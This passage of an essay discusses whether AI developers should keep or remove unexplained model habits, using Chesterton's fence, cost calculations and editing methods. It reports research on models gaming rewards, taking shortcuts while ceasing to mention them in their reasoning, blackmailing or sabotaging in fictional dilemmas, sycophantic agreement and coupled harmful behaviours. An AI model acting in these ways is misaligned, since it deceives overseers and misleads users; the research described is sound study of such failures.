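The 12-point loss when Wang, Feng and colleagues blocked similar words in small distilled models may have occurred because those models had already learned to rely on the words and had no chance to adjust. A student that never learns to write "wait" can learn another way to begin a check. Kou and colleagues provide some support for this explanation. They fine-tuned a small model to open sentences with "Wait", then gave it 400 steps of reinforcement learning. The word vanished, and accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. Reinforcement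 learning improved the model in other ways too, so the gain doesn't show that "wait" was harmful, only that the model could learn to do without it.

The student models trained on solutions with shuffled steps show that a model can copy words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" without checking its work. Over 92% of their answers began with such a word, before there was anything to reconsider. These models used more of these words than the student model trained on undamaged solutions, but solved fewer problems.

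## Deciding whether to keep, change or remove the behaviour

A developer who blocks a habit and sees no harm has ruled out only the harms they measured. They still have to decide what to do with the habit. The best-known advice is not to remove something before finding out why it is there.

### Chesterton's fence

The advice comes from the English writer G. K. Chesterton's essay collection *The Thing* (1929, according to the Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Lecture 57*). He imagines a fence across a road. One reformer sees no use for it and wants to remove it. A more intelligent reformer refuses to allow this until the first can come back and say what the fence is for. Chesterton was defending the family against social reformers, but he meant the rule to cover small matters and conventions too. He also accepted removing a fence if someone who knows how it arose concludes that its purpose was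 bad or that it no longer serves one.

The rule rests on the premise that the fence "did not grow there". Somebody built it for a reason, and if the builders were about as sensible as we are, our failure to see the reason suggests that we have missed something. An inherited convention doesn't fit this premise, because it may have arisen more or less without anyone choosing it. Nobody at the invented company decided that its assistant should restate requests, and perhaps nobody at the company behind the older assistant did either. Taken literally, the rule would also make useless habits permanent, because nobody could ever identify the use of a habit that has none.

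Even when somebody had a reason for a behaviour, knowing it may not be enough to show that removing the behaviour is safe. The blogger jefftk (2023), in *Accidentally Load Bearing*, describes rebuilding a bathroom in which an upright timber was in the way. He knew it was there as part of the wall of a closet he no longer needed. He could take it out under Chesterton's rule, but earlier alterations to the house had shifted weight onto it, so it was now helping to hold up the second floor. He has often met the same problem in complex computer systems, where the original design documents give the reason for a component but don't cover what has come to depend on it since.

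People can also make the opposite mistake and keep a practice after the reason for it has gone. *Chesterton's Fence vs The Onion in the Varnish* (Burget, 2022) compares the fence with a story by Primo Levi, who worked as a varnish chemist. A varnish recipe from about 1942 included two slices of onion in the boiling linseed oil. Levi asked an older colleague, who explained that before the trade had thermometers, he dipped a slice of onion in the oil and stopped the boiling when it fried.

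In the same chapter, which a reader quotes at length beneath Burget's post, Levi admits that he started such a practice himself. He added ammonium chloride to an anti-rust paint to correct for a faulty ingredient. That ingredient later disappeared from the market, but the factory kept adding ammonium chloride to 20 or 30 tons of paint a month, even though the salt tends to corrode iron. When a younger chemist asked why, the veterans told him that it must have some use and that "one never knows".

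Burget thinks the lesson of both stories is to find out the reason first. Another reader points out that a varnish maker could skip the history, make a batch without the onion and compare the results. This seems the better approach for inherited conventions, because it tests what the habit does now, whether or not anyone ever had a reason for it. It works only if the comparison lasts long enough and covers the right things. Two anti-rust paints might look identical on the day they dry and differ only after several winters.

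### Whether training is likely to have made a habit useful

If tests leave some doubt, the developer has to estimate how likely the behaviour is to have a hidden function. Unexplained human practices are more likely to be useful when they have been selected over many rounds, from many variants, for the outcome that matters, and in a setting that has changed little. AI training meets some of these conditions better than others.

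Copying by itself doesn't count as a round of selection. A developer who fine-tunes a model on all of an older assistant's answers copies good and bad habits alike. One who keeps only the successful attempts does select, but a small advantage takes a long time to show. Suppose an assistant restates the request in 60% of its attempts, and these succeed 80% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. If s is the share of attempts with the habit before selection and s′ the share among the successful ones, then

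$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{0.80}{0.76}$$

One round raises the share from 60% to about 61%, and ten rounds raise it to about 71%. These figures assume perfect copying. If each new model picked up only 90% of the habit, the habit's share would fall to about 55% after the first round, even though it was useful. Assistants have gone through only a few generations since late 2022, too few for slight advantages to have built up in this way.

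Reinforcement learning can select behaviours much faster than selection between model generations, because it compares many answers within a single training run. In the experiment by Kou and colleagues, it eliminated the habit of opening sentences with "Wait" within 400 steps. The number of model generations therefore understates how much selection has occurred, at least for habits that affect the score.

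The score may not measure the outcome that matters, and this is probably the weakest point. Singh (2022), in *Subjective selection and the evolution of complex culture*, argues that people keep the practices that seem to serve their goals, so practices come to look more and more effective. In his view, this process has produced effective technology, but also magic. A model that grades chat answers selects in much the same way, favouring answers that look good. Tests that run a program's code are closer to a real outcome, but they cover only what somebody thought to test.

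For each habit, the developer should ask whether its possible function could have affected the score. The word "wait" might help readers spot errors, but the score didn't measure whether they did, so the word's rarity in models trained only with reinforcement learning is not evidence against that function. Similarly, restating a request might prevent someone from turning up on the wrong day, but a grader who sees only the reply can't tell whether it did.

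Selecting for the right outcome can also preserve habits that did not help produce it. Forethought describes an experiment in which researchers told a model to look for ways of cheating on its tasks, then kept only the attempts in which it had not cheated. A second model, trained on these attempts with the instruction removed, still acquired a tendency to cheat, apparently from the reasoning they contained.

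Reinforcement learning can also only select for or against a habit by comparing answers that show it with answers that don't, and a very common habit may rarely have been absent. If training samples eight answers to each question and the assistant restates the request 60% of the time, about 98% of groups will contain both kinds of answer. If it restates the request 99% of the time, only about 8% will. In the other 92%, restating makes no difference to which answers training favours. Training may therefore have tested a habit least when the habit looks most firmly established.

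The setting has also changed quickly. The Scholar's Stage, a blog on history and politics, argues that modern societies change so much within two or three generations that the conditions that would make a new tradition useful are gone before it can develop. Assistants have changed in much less time. Restating a request helps a user who reads each reply before the assistant acts. If the assistant works alone overnight, nobody reads the restatement in the log until after the assistant has made a wrong booking. A habit could also gain a function in a new setting, for instance if a monitoring program began to check those logs.

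Where a habit occurs is another clue to whether it has a function. The Scholar's Stage quotes an example from Joseph Henrich about the Kantu, farmers in Borneo who choose where to plant by watching and listening to birds. Henrich believes that this in effect randomises their choices, which protects them from expecting a recently flooded place to be safe and from crowding into the spot where a neighbour had a good harvest. His evidence is that the custom spread after rice arrived in the seventeenth century but is missing or weak among people in northern Borneo who irrigate their fields. It is also weak among foragers, but this is less useful evidence because they have few plots to choose. A developer could similarly check when the assistant restates requests. If it restates ambiguous requests much more often than clear ones, the habit is more likely to have a function. If it restates "thanks,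 that's all" just as often, the habit is probably indiscriminate, although it might still do some good by accident.

A developer has less reason to trust an unexplained habit that came from AI training than one that came from a long human tradition. A habit that plausibly raises success on tasks with checkable answers still deserves some benefit of the doubt, but a stylistic habit from fine-tuning deserves much less, unless people or software have come to rely on it.

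### The case against leaving habits alone

The famous examples of harm from abandoning tradition are not a fair sample. Manioc makes a good story because the damage is slow and hard to trace, and reasoning is least reliable in such cases. The story also leaves out what people gained by saving time, and it compares one person's brief reasoning with centuries of trial and error. Accepting only changes that could never make anything worse would rule out almost all changes, including most of those that created the traditions.

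Developers also have an advantage over villagers, who cannot repeat the same years without a tradition to see what changes. A developer can run the same model on the same requests with and without a habit, and can restore the old version if something goes wrong. The Scholar's Stage argues that some traditions are probably mere drift and that there is no way to tell these from the useful ones, but this is too pessimistic for software.

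Keeping a behaviour also has consequences, which Forethought examines for the written rules that companies set for their models. The companies intend these rules to be temporary. OpenAI writes its rules for roughly the next three months, and Anthropic expects to change its document in important ways. But Forethought argues that rules written for today's models may end up governing far more capable ones that run for longer and have a larger role in society, and it describes four kinds of inertia that could cause this.

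- **Direct inertia** is the way inherited conventions persist, through training data and without anyone's decision.
- **Institutional inertia** comes from within the company. Lawyers, engineers and managers have agreed on the current rules, staff have built training systems around them, and some are proud of having written them. In a period of very rapid progress, people under pressure might keep the old rules simply because they had more urgent things to decide.
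- **User-and-developer inertia** comes from outside. OpenAI found it hard to withdraw GPT-4o partly because users were attached to its manner. Software that relies on an assistant's behaviour can hold it in place even more firmly, as has happened with old technical standards for the web.
- **Norm-setting inertia** comes from public expectations. If everyone knows that assistants are impartial about politicians, a company or government that wants a partial one will meet resistance.

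These forces don't all apply equally to an unwritten habit. Nobody has negotiated over the habit of restating requests or takes pride in it, so institutional inertia should be weak. The public may never notice it, so there may be no norm to defend. But users and software can still depend on an unwritten habit. Inertia can also protect good behaviour, as the impartiality example shows, so the argument is not a reason to remove everything. Timing matters because more software may come to rely on a habit each month that a company keeps it, so a removal that would have been harmless this year could break something next year.

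Forethought recommends paying special attention when models start doing something new, before their behaviour is established. Its example is how assistants treat people other than their own users. When running a vending machine, Claude might give an absurdly generous deal to a customer who asks nicely, or it might bargain very hard. If later models inherit either tendency before anyone has chosen between them, it could be difficult to change.

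### Putting numbers on the choice

A rough calculation shows which facts matter most. Let p be the chance that the habit has a hidden function, h the harm per month if that function is lost, and d the number of months before someone notices the loss and repairs it. Let c be the monthly cost of keeping the habit, and T the number of months the company would keep it. Removing it is the better choice if

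$$p \times h \times d < c \times T$$

Suppose that restating requests costs the invented company $1,000 a month in slower answers, and that it would keep the habit for two years. The company estimates a 5% chance that the habit prevents wrong bookings that would cost $200,000 a month, and it expects to need three months to notice and fix the problem. The expected cost of removing the habit is 0.05 × $200,000 × 3 = $30,000. Keeping it costs $1,000 × 24 = $24,000, so the company should keep it.

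If the company could notice and repair the damage in one month, the loss from removal would be only 10, and the company should remove the habit. The choice reverses because a mistaken removal would do less harm, even though the habit itself is the same.

Faster detection also makes the decision depend less on guesswork. The last column of the table shows the probability of a hidden function at which the two options are equally good.

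| Time to notice and repair the loss | Expected cost of removal | Cost of keeping | Chance of a function at which the costs are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 30 | 24 | 4% |
| 1 month | 10 | 24 | 12% |
| 1 week (a quarter of a month) | 2.5 | 24 | 48% |

If the company would take three months to detect harm from removing the habit, the decision depends on whether the chance that the habit has a function is 4% or 5%, and nobody can estimate it that precisely. If detection would take one week, removal is right even if the company puts that chance at almost 50%. The company may find it easier to improve its monitoring of bookings than to agree on the chance.

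The time T is easy to underestimate. If the next model inherits the habit and the company keeps it for four years, the loss from keeping it is 48, and removal becomes the better choice even if detection takes three months. If the company plans to replace the assistant in six months with one that won't inherit the habit, the loss from keeping it is only 6, and removal isn't worthwhile even if detection takes only one month.

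The formula slightly overstates the 24 saved by removal, because if the habit turns out to be useful and the company restores it, the company starts paying for it again. In the three-month case, removal saves 0.95 × 24 + 0.05 × 3, or about 23, which doesn't change any of these choices. More seriously, a developer who applies the formula to one habit at a time can miss a function that several habits serve together, as silly rules might.

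The formula doesn't work when the harm is irreversible, because it assumes that restoring the habit ends the damage. Suppose the restatement also gives users a chance to stop the assistant from deleting the wrong archive, and that losing an archive would cost $10 million. Multiplying by months no longer makes sense, since noticing the mistake within the hour doesn't bring the archive back. If removing the habit has a 5% chance of leading to one such loss, the expected cost is 0.05 × $10 million = $500,000, compared with $24,000 for keeping it. The two options would cost the same if that chance were 0.24%, which is far below what the company could estimate reliably.

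If people could die or suffer permanent injury, it is also doubtful that saving some users a few seconds can make up for it, even if the calculated benefit is greater than the calculated harm. The risk of such harm can be a reason to remove a habit as well as a reason to keep it. For example, an assistant that gives up correct answers under pressure might one day agree to a fatal dose of a drug.

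### Options between keeping and removing

The company can limit the restatement to requests where a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose that the 10% of requests that change other people's calendars account for 90% of the possible harm. Keeping the restatement for these requests costs 2.4 over two years. Dropping it for the rest adds an expected cost of 0.05 × 20 × 3 = 3. The total is 5.4, much less than keeping it everywhere or removing it everywhere. This relies on guessing correctly where the harm would occur. If the restatement actually served to give another program records of routine requests, the company would have removed it from the conversations where it was needed.

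The developer can also replace the habit with an explicit rule, such as "before moving a meeting, state the old and new dates and wait for the user to confirm". Later developers can read a rule, argue with it and make sure new models learn it, whereas a habit that nobody knows about can fade unnoticed.

The rule may preserve the wrong part of the habit. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives the example of an apprentice who has learned to wrap sinew around an arrow just below its stone tip. The wrapping seems to be there to hold the tip on, but its main purpose is to stop the shaft from splitting. When the apprentice moves somewhere without sinew, she uses a copper ring, which holds the tip, but the shaft splits on the first impact. A company that thought restating was a courtesy could make the same mistake by replacing it with "Happy to help!" Before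 adopting a rule, the developer should measure the same outcomes with the rule, with the original habit and with neither. It also helps to record the reason beside the rule, and when that reason would no longer apply, because a separate report can get lost, as Levi's report on the ammonium chloride had been ten years later.

Testing before deciding often involves little expected loss. Suppose the company keeps the habit for two more months while hiding the restatement from 2% of users, and the test has an 80% chance of detecting a function if there is one. Keeping the habit during the test adds about 2 to the expected loss, and the risk to the users in the test adds 0.4. There is a 4% chance that the test detects a function and the company keeps the habit for the other 22 months, which adds about 0.9. There is a 1% chance that the test misses a real function and the company removes the habit,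 which adds 0.01 × 200 × 3 = 6. The total is about 9.3, plus the staff's time. Most of it comes from the chance of missing a function, so a longer or larger test could be worth the extra loss and staff time.

The company can use the delay to prepare for either decision. For written rules, Forethought suggests building the training examples and tests for an alternative behaviour in advance, and trying it on a small internal model. The same preparation would let the company remove the restating habit, or put it back, in days instead of months. The company should also set a date for the decision, because without one it could easily end up keeping the habit for good, as happened with the ammonium chloride.

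## Ways of editing a behaviour, and what else they change

Suppose the invented company decides to drop the restating habit for routine requests. It could add a line to the assistant's standing instructions the same day, or spend months training the habit out of the next model. The method determines how easily the company can reverse the decision and what else may change along with the habit.

### Where each method acts

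The table compares six common methods.

| Method | What the developer changes | How to undo it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The text the model reads before each conversation | Delete the instruction | The model ignores it, or related behaviours appear too |
| Steering | The model's internal activity as it writes | Switch it off | It works only at some settings, and can also bring out related behaviours |
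| Filtering training data | The examples the next model learns from | Put the examples back and train again | It misses examples with different wording and discards good ones |
| Changing the reward signal | The scores in reinforcement learning | Return to an earlier version and train again | The model hides the behaviour or finds another way to score well |
| Further fine-tuning | The weights, using examples of the preferred behaviour | Restore the old weights | Other behaviours change, or the edit works only on cases like the examples |
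| Unlearning | The weights, by making chosen responses less likely | Restore the old weights | It misses any behaviour the developer can't already describe |

Steering uses the same kind of vector that helped to explain subliminal learning. Researchers record the model's average internal activity in answers that show a behaviour, and subtract its average activity in answers that don't. If v is the difference and h is the model's activity at some point in its next answer, steering replaces h with

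$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it. Setting α to zero restores the original model, because the weights never changed. The developer can undo an instruction just as quickly, but undoing a filter or a new reward signal means another round of training.

### Why OpenAI told Codex not to mention goblins

OpenAI's four fixes for its models' overuse of "goblin" and other creature words included retiring the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removing the reward signal that had favoured those words, and filtering training data that contained them. Creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking after the personality was retired.

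The new reward and the filter came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training when staff found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested the model in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the text that Codex gives the model at the start of a session.

OpenAI also published a short command for users who wanted the goblins back. It copies GPT-5.5's instructions into a new file, leaves out every line containing the word "goblins", and starts Codex with the rest. Few edits to a model are this easy to undo. But the instruction leaves the tendency in the weights, so any other product that uses GPT-5.5 would need its own instruction. OpenAI gives no figures on how well the instruction worked or whether it changed anything else about the answers.

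The filter acts on the source of the habit, but a list of words is imprecise. Filtering out every mention of frogs, for example, would have removed mostly legitimate ones. A list would also have missed whimsical comparisons that used none of its words. The restating habit has no fixed wording, so another model would have to pick out the examples, and it would also make mistakes.

When words are banned while a model is writing, the habit can also reappear in another form, as the animal names did for Kim and Choi. Asking an older assistant to write new examples without restating requests carries the same risk, but filtering its finished text does not, because the model has no chance to change what it writes in response.

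### When one behaviour brings another with it

Training a model in one behaviour sometimes brings out a second one that nobody was training, a link called a behavioural coupling. *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, October 2026) showed that ordinary-looking documents can create one.

In the first of two training stages, the researchers trained a model to predict 1,000 documents about an invented character, mixed with general web text. The documents included encyclopedia entries, news articles and extracts from novels. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. In the second stage, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the character's two behaviours, such as the rubber-duck style. They then asked it each of ten questions designed to bring out the other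 behaviour ten times, and had another model judge the answers.

After both stages, the models showed the untargeted behaviour in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the character and the model. The model trained to talk like a rubber duck also began urging users to let their friendships fade. Another character was an alien who studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity. A model fine-tuned only to be interested in quantum mechanics produced text about wanting to subjugate humanity.

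Neither stage did this alone. After the document stage, the untargeted behaviour stayed at 0%, so a developer testing the model then would have found nothing wrong. The second stage also had to target a behaviour in the documents. When the researchers fine-tuned one of the models on a similar behaviour instead, such as an interest in chemistry rather than quantum mechanics, the untargeted behaviour appeared in at most 10% of answers, compared with 49% to 93% after fine-tuning on the behaviours in the documents.

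Links can also pass through a third behaviour. The researchers added documents about a second character, who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. No document mentioned whisky together with the rubber-duck style, yet after fine-tuning on that style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of answers. Equivalent tests with the other two characters gave 71% and 100%. An auditor who read the training documents one at a time would not find the link.

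Reversible edits can trigger a coupling too. When the researchers instructed the model to show the targeted behaviour, the other behaviour appeared in 45% to 56% of answers. Steering towards the targeted behaviour produced the other in as many as 60% to 90% of answers, though only at some settings. However, the developer can stop using these methods as soon as something odd appears.

The documents made the link unusually plain. In their instructions for writing them, the researchers described the pair of preferences as a mark of the character, and in one case specified that anyone who preferred a different animal would also prefer a different tree. Real training data rarely spells out a connection like this, so couplings in commercial models may be weaker, but they may also be stronger because those models are trained on far more than 1,000 documents.

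### What coupling implies for removing a habit

All of these experiments added behaviours, but the company wants to remove one. Applying the results to removal is an inference, and some versions of it are more reliable than others.

Developers often remove a habit by training the model to do something else instead. To stop an assistant restating requests, a developer might fine-tune it on brisk answers that go straight to the action. If the model has learned to associate briskness with carelessness, this training might also make it careless. The coupling results apply fairly directly to this case.

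It is a bigger leap to conclude that removing one habit would remove another coupled to it. If restating requests went together with asking before deleting files, for example, the company might lose both. The closest evidence comes from the researchers' test of unlearning. They took a model that had read the documents, collected 1,000 examples of the unwanted behaviour, and trained the model to make those responses less likely. If r is a response's current probability divided by its original probability, the quantity that training reduces for each response is

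$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

where β is a positive number that controls how quickly the pressure eases. At the start, r is 1. With β set to 1, the pressure to lower the probability falls to about 18% of its initial strength once the response is a tenth as likely as before. Training therefore eases off as the behaviour becomes rare, instead of pushing the weights further and further.

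When the researchers then fine-tuned the model on the targeted behaviour, it learned that behaviour normally and the unwanted one stayed at 0%. So unlearning one behaviour in the pair did not stop the model from learning the other. However, the model showed neither behaviour when the unlearning took place. A better test for the company's purposes would start with a model that shows both, remove one and check whether the other remains.

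Unlearning also worked only because the researchers knew which behaviour to suppress, which is why Hahm and colleagues call it a proof of principle. It can't protect a developer from a coupling that nobody has discovered.

Research on editing facts suggests one way to look for such links. Some methods replace a single fact by changing selected weights, which can alter the model's answers about unrelated facts. In *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) give the example of an update about politics that changes an answer about music. They measured how similarly a model represented two facts before any edit, and found that side effects tended to be larger when the representations were more similar. The rank correlations were between 0.70 and 0.92 across three models and five editing methods, but they were probably higher than they would be for random pairs, because the researchers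 chose pairs with a wide range of side effects.

A developer could try the same measurement on habits, but would probably miss some links between them. Hahm and colleagues removed from one behaviour's steering vector everything it shared with the other behaviour's vector. Steering with the remainder still produced the other behaviour in up to 60% to 80% of answers.

### Warmth and sycophancy

Side effects also appear when nobody has planted a link. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had chatbot answers from real conversations with people rewritten in a warmer style, with the same content. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten answers, then asked them questions about general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

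The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. When the user stated a wrong belief, the gap grew to 11 points. The warm models were also about 40% more likely to affirm such beliefs, a behaviour called sycophancy. The problem was worse when users expressed sadness. In the researchers' illustration, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat, and the original model corrects them while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

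The researchers suspect that the link comes from human writing, in which people who want to seem kind often avoid contradicting each other. If so, the models had already learned to associate warmth with agreement before anyone fine-tuned them, much as Hahm and colleagues' models learned about Ducky.

Standard tests mostly did not reveal the change. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and school mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. A developer who checked only these results could have released the warm models without noticing the problem.

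To test whether any fine-tuning would have had this effect, the researchers trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same answers. Changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. This makes it unlikely that fine-tuning itself caused the effect, though the warm and cold answers may have differed in other ways too.

The cold models had a style removed rather than added, with little or no harm to their accuracy. This is mildly encouraging for a developer who wants to cut something that looks like padding. But accuracy tests can't measure what warmth does for users, such as whether it keeps a distressed user in the conversation long enough to get help.

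### Removing the sign and leaving the problem

In reinforcement learning, a model can get a high score by taking a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Developers penalise this when they catch it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied such a penalty to the model's written reasoning as well.

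Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the results of a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. During training, open discussion of shortcuts in the model's reasoning, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

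The fall in open discussion could be misleading. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, there were about 126 at the end for every 100 at the start.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

The model mentioned nearly as many shortcuts as before, apparently in fewer or different words, and took four times as many without mentioning them. A count of the words alone would wrongly suggest that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

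In a comparable run where the scoring system no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them in the penalised run. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, which might have become more common during training anyway.

Training away the assistant's habit of restating requests carries a similar risk. The assistant could misread requests just as often, and users would no longer have the restatement to alert them. Before penalising a behaviour, developers should therefore check whether it causes a problem or only makes one visible.

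It would be better to change whatever makes the problem common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait spread. A developer who identified the pressure behind a habit might be able to adjust that pressure without penalising the habit's visible sign. OpenAI did something like this when it removed the reward that favoured mentions of goblins instead of penalising the word.

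### Training with reasons

An edit can also be too narrow. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where a model could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests.

The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its ethics and values, and deleted those instructions before training. With the best set of these responses, the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant did the right thing in both sets of examples, but in the second set it explained why more often.

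Training on conversations where the user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice was even more efficient, though these looked nothing like the test. Three million tokens of advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of test-like cases. The advice also improved the model's results in a separate automated audit, while the test-like cases did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like cases, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

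It is less certain that the reasons themselves caused the improvement. While the advice was being prepared, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's written account of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the model misbehaved in 19% of tests, barely less than before. But rewriting could have improved the responses in several ways besides giving better reasons.

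Deleting instructions before training can also make seemingly temporary edits last. If a company trains its next model on answers that an older one wrote under an instruction, the next model can learn the behaviour without ever seeing the instruction. A later model trained on Codex sessions might therefore avoid mentioning goblins long after OpenAI deleted the line about them.

### When nobody knows the reason

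A developer who wants to keep an unexplained convention can't train the next model on the reason for it. They could invent a reason. If the convention is restating requests, for example, they could teach the model that doing so is polite, but the model might then stop whenever a user seemed to be in a hurry, which is when misreadings may be most likely. The model would also probably give the invented reason later as its own explanation of the habit, and a future developer might mistake that for evidence of the real one.

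A developer who wants to remove the convention is in a better position, because they know why they are making the edit. They could train the assistant on examples that explain that most users skim the restatement and want a faster answer. But Kutasov and colleagues value reasons because these carry over to new situations, which the developer may want to avoid when the habit is unexplained. An assistant that learned to put speed first might also stop asking for confirmation before it deletes an archive.

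Narrow examples therefore seem safer here. Kutasov and colleagues themselves think it makes sense to train directly on the cases in question when the problem is narrow, such as a single trick for getting round a model's safeguards. The company could use examples that leave out the restatement for routine requests and keep it for risky ones. If the company includes a reason, it should admit what it doesn't know: "We are dropping this sentence for routine requests because most users skim it, but we have not ruled out that it has some other use."

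Training aimed at one behaviour may also change others. The Nerdy reward applied to only one personality, but the goblins also appeared outside it, and training for a warm tone changed answers about medicine. But in Anthropic's experiments, good behaviour in one set of dilemmas hardly carried over to a slightly different set. Developers can't yet reliably predict how far the effects of training will spread, which is the main reason to begin with edits they can undo.

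### Which edit to try first

For a habit whose function is unknown, a cautious developer could work through the methods in this order, moving on only when the previous one doesn't work well enough:

1. Add an instruction, at first in a small share of conversations. Word it narrowly, for example "do not restate requests that only read the calendar".
2. If the model ignores the instruction, try steering, at the weakest setting that works.
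3. Fine-tune a copy of the model, preferably by training a small add-on that the developer can detach, and leave the original weights alone.
4. Change the training data or the reward signal for the next model. This deals with the source, but the developer will find out about any mistake only after an expensive training run.
5. Use unlearning for a specific behaviour that the developer can describe and has good reason to want gone, such as a harmful one coupled to the habit.

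An instruction that causes no trouble is only moderate evidence that training will be safe too. Hahm and colleagues' instructions never brought out the second behaviour in more than 56% of answers on average, while fine-tuning the same model brought it out in as many as 93%. Trying the gentlest method first also assumes that the habit is fairly harmless. If an assistant is giving dangerous medical advice, its developer shouldn't spend weeks on that method before trying others.

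A developer should make one change at a time. OpenAI could attribute the drop in goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking to the retirement of the Nerdy personality because it made that change separately. It then changed both the reward and the training data, so if a later model mentioned goblins less, OpenAI would not be able to tell which change had worked, or which had caused any new problem. Separate training runs for each change would take more compute, but a developer could do them on a small model first.

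The company must also keep the old version usable, which means saving its instructions, training data and reward signal as well as its weights. The old weights are enough to bring back the old assistant, but to put a lost habit into a newer one, the company would need the examples it had filtered out.

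## Checking for harm after the change

The invented company has told its assistant to stop restating routine requests, and it wants to know whether the change did any harm. The assistant passes all the tests the company runs on every new version, which cover arithmetic, coding, dangerous requests and simple bookings. But each test checks for a particular failure, and nobody thought to include a user who reads the restatement and objects, so the results look the same whether or not the assistant restates requests.

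Writing more tests helps only with failures that somebody can imagine. The company also needs to look for changes nobody predicted and to track what happens to users.

### Searching for changes nobody predicted

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau et al., 2026) describes an automated search for differences between a model and an edited version of it. Both versions answer the same prompts, which are grouped by topic so that a difference in topic can't be mistaken for a difference between the models.

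For each topic, a language model reads 20 responses from each version and writes a short hypothesis about how they differ. A second language model then tests the hypothesis on responses to prompts that were not shown to the first. It reads one response at a time, without being told which version wrote it, and gives it a score from 0 to 100 for how well it fits the description of the original model. The measure of success is AUC, the probability that a random response from the original scores higher than a random response from the edited version, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect hypothesis gives 1.

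A search that tries many hypotheses will confirm some by luck. With 135 hypotheses and the usual 5% threshold, about seven would pass even if the two versions were identical. Pope and colleagues therefore rank the hypotheses by p-value (the chance that guessing would do at least as well), starting with the smallest, and find the largest k for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{135} \times 0.05$$

They accept the first k hypotheses. If only one passes, its p-value must be below 0.0004, but if 50 pass, the fiftieth p-value need only be below 0.019. This limits the expected share of false hypotheses among those accepted to about 5%.

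The researchers tested the method on differences they had planted themselves. They instructed a copy of a Gemini model to answer like a particular kind of person, such as a Hindu, a music lover or someone who wants power. They tried 36 personas four times each, and counted only hypotheses from prompts about other subjects. In every run, at least one hypothesis identified the persona, and on average 65% of the topics produced a hypothesis that identified it. The Hindu persona, for example, was recognisable from an answer about same-sex attraction that cited the Vedas.

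This was a fairly easy test, because an instruction to play a character can affect almost every answer. Personas that the model hardly expressed were harder to find, and opposition to LGBTQ rights showed up in only 10% of topics.

A real edit gave more informative results. The researchers changed ten facts in a Llama 3 model by adjusting selected weights, so that it would say, for example, that the theatre director Abel Seyler was living in Tirana, Albania, when he died. The model's scores on a standard personality test, which measures how readily a model says yes or no to a statement, shifted by an average of only 1.5 percentage points. On the same 135 topics, the search confirmed an average of 41 hypotheses. The edited model digressed into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and described film actors as exiles or political prisoners. It answered personal questions in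 the style of a psychological questionnaire, and was somewhat more likely to justify deception or harm.

Pope and colleagues suspect that the edited facts caused the political drift and that the format of the editing prompts caused the questionnaire style, but they didn't test either explanation. The ethical change is the most worrying but also one of the faintest, with AUCs of only about 0.6 in the examples they give. The number of confirmed hypotheses also depends on which model does the scoring. Averaged over three sets of prompts, it was 29 with a Qwen model and 14 with a Gemini model.

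The choice of prompts matters too. Another edit was meant to make a model forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 hypotheses from the personality prompts passed, but about 10 of 50 passed when the prompts were unfinished sentences about people, professions and beliefs. The edited model more often left these sentences incomplete or got facts wrong, which a developer who used only the personality prompts would have missed.

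At about nine cents per hypothesis, the company could afford to run the search on its own booking requests, but it would mostly learn what it already knows, that the assistant no longer restates them. The search compares single responses of at most 112 tokens, with no user replies, so it would miss a wrong booking discovered later or a user's growing dependence on the assistant over several weeks. It can also miss rare behaviour. If something happens in 1% of responses, 82% of samples of 20 responses won't include it.

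### How many conversations it takes to rule out a rare harm

Suppose every conversation has the same small chance p of causing harm, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no harm in n conversations is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

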